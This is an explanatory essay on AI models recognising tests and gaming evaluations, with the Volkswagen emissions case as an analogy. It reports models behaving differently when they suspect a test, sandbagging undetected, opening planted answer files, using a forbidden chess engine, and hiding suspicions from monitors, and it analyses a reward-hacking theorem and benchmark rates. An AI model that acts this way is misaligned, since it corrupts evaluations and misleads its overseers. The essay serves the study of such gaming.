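Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of test recognition. Regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, with the car running on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Software in the car checked whether signals such as the steering angle, speed and running time matched those of a test, and turned the pollution controls fully on if they did. In ordinary driving it turned them down, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

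The laboratory readings were accurate, and more of them would have given the same result. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap between laboratory and road emissions by using portable equipment to test cars on ordinary roads. In their measurements, published in 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for over a year before admitting the deception in September 2015.

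The European Union has required a road test for new car models since September 2017. Portable equipment on the car measures its emissions during 90 to 120 minutes of driving through towns, countryside and motorways. Regulators at first allowed nitrogen oxide emissions on the road to reach 2.1 times the laboratory limit, then cut this to about one and a half times. The test still restricts temperature, altitude and driving style, so a manufacturer could tune a car to do well only within those limits. But they cover a large part of normal driving, and a car that is clean throughout that range is close to what the regulators wanted.

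An exhaust analyser works as well on a motorway as in a laboratory, but AI evaluators have no equivalent instrument. Although they can observe an agent doing real work, that work comes without an answer key, so moving the evaluation out of the test environment often makes it hard again to tell gamed work from honest work.

### What models do when they notice

Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into evaluations and real use. Given one evaluation and one real use at random, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with a human baseline of 92%. However, a model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested unless asked.

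To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to alter that recognition and nothing else. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, edited models' written reasoning. The models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when the reasoning identified the situation as a test, and more when it treated the situation as real. The researchers had also trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, which cut their rate from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model mentioned being tested more often, so some of that improvement may have come from recognising tests. When researchers at Anthropic suppressed internal activity associated with recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour similarly increased in some settings.

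CheatBench seems to show the opposite. Agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated in 74.6% of runs, and the others in 62.3%. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of suspicion, because finding the planted bait would make an agent more likely both to suspect a test and to cheat. The result does show that suspicion often fails to stop an agent. In one run, Claude Opus 5 had seven protein designs rejected and went looking for a colleague's submission. It wrote that using the work would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look, then opened the file with its next command.

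OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how a grader will score or monitor the work, from *oversight gaming*, which is acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the evaluation result is supposed to mean. A model that works out what a vague question is testing and then answers it honestly is only metagaming.

OpenAI can count the model's suspicions only when the model writes them down. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. In tests where OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected. A drop in the number of written suspicions could therefore mean that the model has fewer of them or that it leaves more of them out, and training against a monitor can cause the model to leave them out.

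The test in the system card that comes closest to real use is a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. In it, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is better evidence than an artificial scenario because tasks from ordinary work give an agent fewer signs that it is being tested. But the monitor can only flag misbehaviour it recognises, which is harder when a model writes down less.

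OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's tool use outside the company. If the monitor is always on, the agent gains nothing by recognising a test, because it has no unmonitored work in which to behave differently. Constant monitoring is the best available defence against test recognition when the gaming is of a kind that a monitor can detect. It doesn't help with a payment design that is persuasive but unsound.

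### A chess engine and an unclear rule

All of this assumes that people agree on what counts as gaming. Dean Valentine, writing for Goodhart Labs in 2026, had agents play chess in an environment where they could reach a chess engine through a local connection. Asking the engine for a move counted as cheating. In the instructions, the agents were told that they were being tested on their ability to play chess, but also that the testers wanted to measure their "ability to beat current best-in-class chess algorithms".

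Phan and colleagues repeated the experiment, changing only that second sentence so that it included the phrase "chess ability with other players". Each figure comes from 20 games.

| Agent | Used the engine, original wording | Used the engine, new wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30% | 0% |

Phan and colleagues argue that the original sentence sets an impossible task, since no agent can beat the best engines by its own play, and so leaves the agent's goal unclear. One could reply that "ability to play chess" was clear enough. An employer who wanted a win by any means would be happy for the agent to use an engine, but one who wanted to know how well the agent plays would not. The original instructions fit the second employer better but don't rule out the first.

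None of the three conditions helps in this case. A log can record every request to the engine, but it can't show whether a request was cheating. A surprise inspection works no better than an announced one, because an agent that thinks the engine is allowed has no reason to hide using it. And because somebody has to settle the rule after the game, the agent's account of how it understood the rule becomes part of the evidence, so the agent can influence the verdict.

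Stating the rule in the prompt often works. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to the instructions across all ten kinds of task, GPT-6 Astra's cheating score fell from 47.4% to 2.8%. The instruction worked less well for Claude Fable 5.1, which still opened planted proofs in 60% of the mathematics tasks. With earlier models, a clearer request could fail completely. MIRI reproduces a test, apparently from METR's work in 2025, in which reward hacking rose from 80% to 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods the task's designer probably intended.

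Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew (*This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*) that developers have made models "extremely rabid instruction followers". That makes stated rules more effective, but badly worded ones more dangerous. People also can't state a rule they haven't thought of. Most people who hire a designer, for example, have never listed everything they would object to, and they discover some of their objections only when they see the result.

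People sometimes disagree even after thinking about the goal. For the *Beam Model Technical Report*, three people each labelled 600 responses by whether the model had answered, refused, redirected the user or done something else. Their agreement was 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.8 when refusing and redirecting were counted together. Merging the categories made the measure more consistent, but it no longer works for anyone who wants to know whether a model offers a distressed user some help or simply declines.

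### What the theorem on unhackable rewards says

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, gives a precise definition of a measure that never does harm when it is raised. A *policy* is a rule that tells the agent what to do in each situation, possibly with some randomness. A proxy reward is *hackable* if some policy B has a higher expected score than another policy A on the proxy but a lower one on the true reward. It is *unhackable* if no such pair exists.

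Their main result concerns the set of all policies, including random ones, in a given environment. A proxy in this setting is unhackable only if

- it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or
- one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

A proxy that distinguishes between policies at all is hackable unless it ranks every policy as the true objective does. Leaving out even a minor term makes it hackable.

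The reason is that expected reward is a weighted sum. Each action in each situation has a reward, and a policy's value adds up those rewards, weighted by how often the policy leads to them. Suppose *x* is the amount of working code an agent produces and *y* the amount of readable code, with

true reward = *x* + *y*

proxy = *x* + 0.9 × *y*

If the agent gains 1 unit of *x* and gives up 1.05 of *y*, the proxy rises by 0.055 and the true reward falls by 0.05, even though the proxy looks nearly perfect. For any two sums with different relative weights, some trade of this kind raises one and lowers the other. Because policies can be random, an agent can shift its behaviour by small amounts in every direction the environment permits, so some pair of policies differs by such a trade.

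The theorem doesn't establish how large the loss is, and in the example it is tiny. It also doesn't imply that training will find policy B. The policy with the highest proxy score may even be the best one. If the agent can produce up to 10 units of each kind of code at once, the policy that produces 10 of each scores highest on both rewards, even though the proxy is hackable.

The result also changes when the agent has fewer options. Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike has a useful unhackable proxy that doesn't copy the true ranking exactly. The proxy might, for example, treat two policies as equal when one is slightly better. This applies to an evaluator choosing among five finished repairs, but not to an agent free to try anything. The theorem is a reason to distrust claims that a broad measure is impossible to game, and to restrict what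 the agent can do while still measuring and improving the metric.

The theorem also assumes a single true reward. The chess example has two candidates, winning by any means and playing well unaided, and they rank some policies in opposite orders. A measure that matches one exactly is therefore hackable by the standard of the other. Improving the measure can't fix this until someone chooses which of the two to treat as the true reward.

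### Two benchmarks, very different rates

The lack of a reliable defence might matter little if new models have mostly stopped gaming. The best evidence that they have is a reward hacking benchmark published in late 2026 by Gray Swan, an AI security company. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, while two other companies' models had rates above 50%.

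CheatBench gives much higher rates for most of the same model families. The table includes its results with the "Don't cheat!" reminder, which Phan and colleagues tried on only some models.

| Model | CheatBench | CheatBench with reminder | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Astra | 47.4% (GPT-6) | 2.8% (GPT-6) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| Claude Fable | 46.0% (5.1) | 13.1% (5.1) | 4.1% (5.2) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | Not tested | 4.1% |
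| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | Not tested | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.9% | 58.9% | 62.8% |

Much of the gap seems to come from how explicit each benchmark's rules are. According to the Beam report, Gray Swan counts a hack when an agent breaks a stated rule. In CheatBench, the agent mostly has to use common sense about what counts as cheating. For example, the instructions might say that an interviewer will assess the agent's writing, but not forbid it to read another candidate's story. Phan and colleagues left out such bans deliberately, because an explicit ban turns the task into a test of following instructions and hints that someone may be checking.

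The reminder column supports this explanation, because an explicit warning brings CheatBench's rates much closer to Gray Swan's. Gemini 3.8 Flash is the only model with the same version in all three columns, and its rate is high in all three. GPT-6 Astra's rate falls almost to that of its successor. The newer version may also have improved, but most of the difference between 47.4% and 0.8% can be explained without that.

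CheatBench also puts agents under unusual pressure, because honest work can't pass several of its checks. The jigsaw checker accepts only a planted, incorrect piece count, and the protein checker accepts only planted sequences. The story grader awards a tie only for text that nearly matches the other candidate's. In the drawing contest, every valid entry finishes sixth. The instructions don't reveal this, so the tasks look difficult instead of broken. Agents game more when they are stuck, so these rates probably overstate how often they would cheat on work they can do.

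Its counting rules are strict too. Opening the first few lines of an answer file usually counts as cheating, even if the agent reports it afterwards. The cheating rate also depends on the harness, the software around the model. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of runs with its developer's harness and 96.6% with a general one. A company choosing a model should test it with the harness it will use.

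### Whether newer models game less

Some kinds of gaming have clearly declined from one model to the next. On CheatBench's nine categories other than sycophancy, Claude Opus 5 averaged 48.8%, and its successor, Opus 5.5, averaged about 11%.

Over a longer period the trend is less encouraging. GPT-5 opened the colleague's protein designs in 5% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 70%, while the rate rose from 0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 100% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. On the story task, however, OpenAI's rate fell from 95% with GPT-5 to 35% with Astra. Across four tasks on matched examples, the two older models found fewer of the planted clues than Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and also acted less often on the ones they found. Their better record is therefore partly due to being worse at searching.

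AISI's tests of hacking ability show no clear trend in cheating from older to newer models. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 475 runs each. CyberScoop reports that AISI found no relation between cheating and capability, and that its researchers suspect training and alignment methods instead. The sharp improvement between two versions of Claude Opus fits that explanation. Developers can reduce gaming, but a newer model won't necessarily game less.

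A low rate of gaming on known scenarios can also understate how often an agent games elsewhere. If 5% of the situations an agent meets would reliably lead it to game, a random set of 25 scenarios would include none of them about 28% of the time. Benchmarks aren't random samples, because their designers include the kinds of gaming they have thought of. Developers can also train against published examples.

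Small changes to a scenario can greatly change a model's behaviour. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes a test in which the safe way of doing a task kept failing and a harmful tool worked. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest rate of harmful choices without pressure, at 2.2%. Its rate rose to 10.5% under the most pressure, and to 40.3% when the testers also gave the tool a harmless name, although the model still had a description of the consequences. Similarly, Thaman found no exploits by Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet the later Claude Opus 5 often opened the planted files in the tests by Roth and colleagues. These were different models and tasks, but the later result shows that the earlier zero did not mean Anthropic had solved the problem.

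The testers themselves are cautious about what their results show. Phan and colleagues write that a low score means only that an agent "did not take the opportunities we planted". OpenAI revised its system card six days after publication to state that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. Anthropic warns that its audits may find different rates for different models partly because the auditors haven't found the scenario that would make a particular model fail.

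Even a 0.8% rate matters. Gray Swan wants rates very close to zero because agents get chances to game a metric many times a day. If a company runs 1,000 agents and each gets ten chances a day, a 0.8% rate means about 80 cases a day.

The larger limitation is that these benchmarks score agents automatically, so they can count only acts that plainly break a rule, such as opening a planted file or calling a forbidden engine. They measure answer copying and tampering well, but access limits can already do much to prevent both. CheatBench's sycophancy test covers one narrow form of persuasion, and a model may score well simply because it recognises the scenarios. No benchmark can count violations of a goal that people haven't agreed on, so a company could choose the model with the lowest rate on both lists and still get a payment system that loses customers' money despite impressing the company's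 reviewers.
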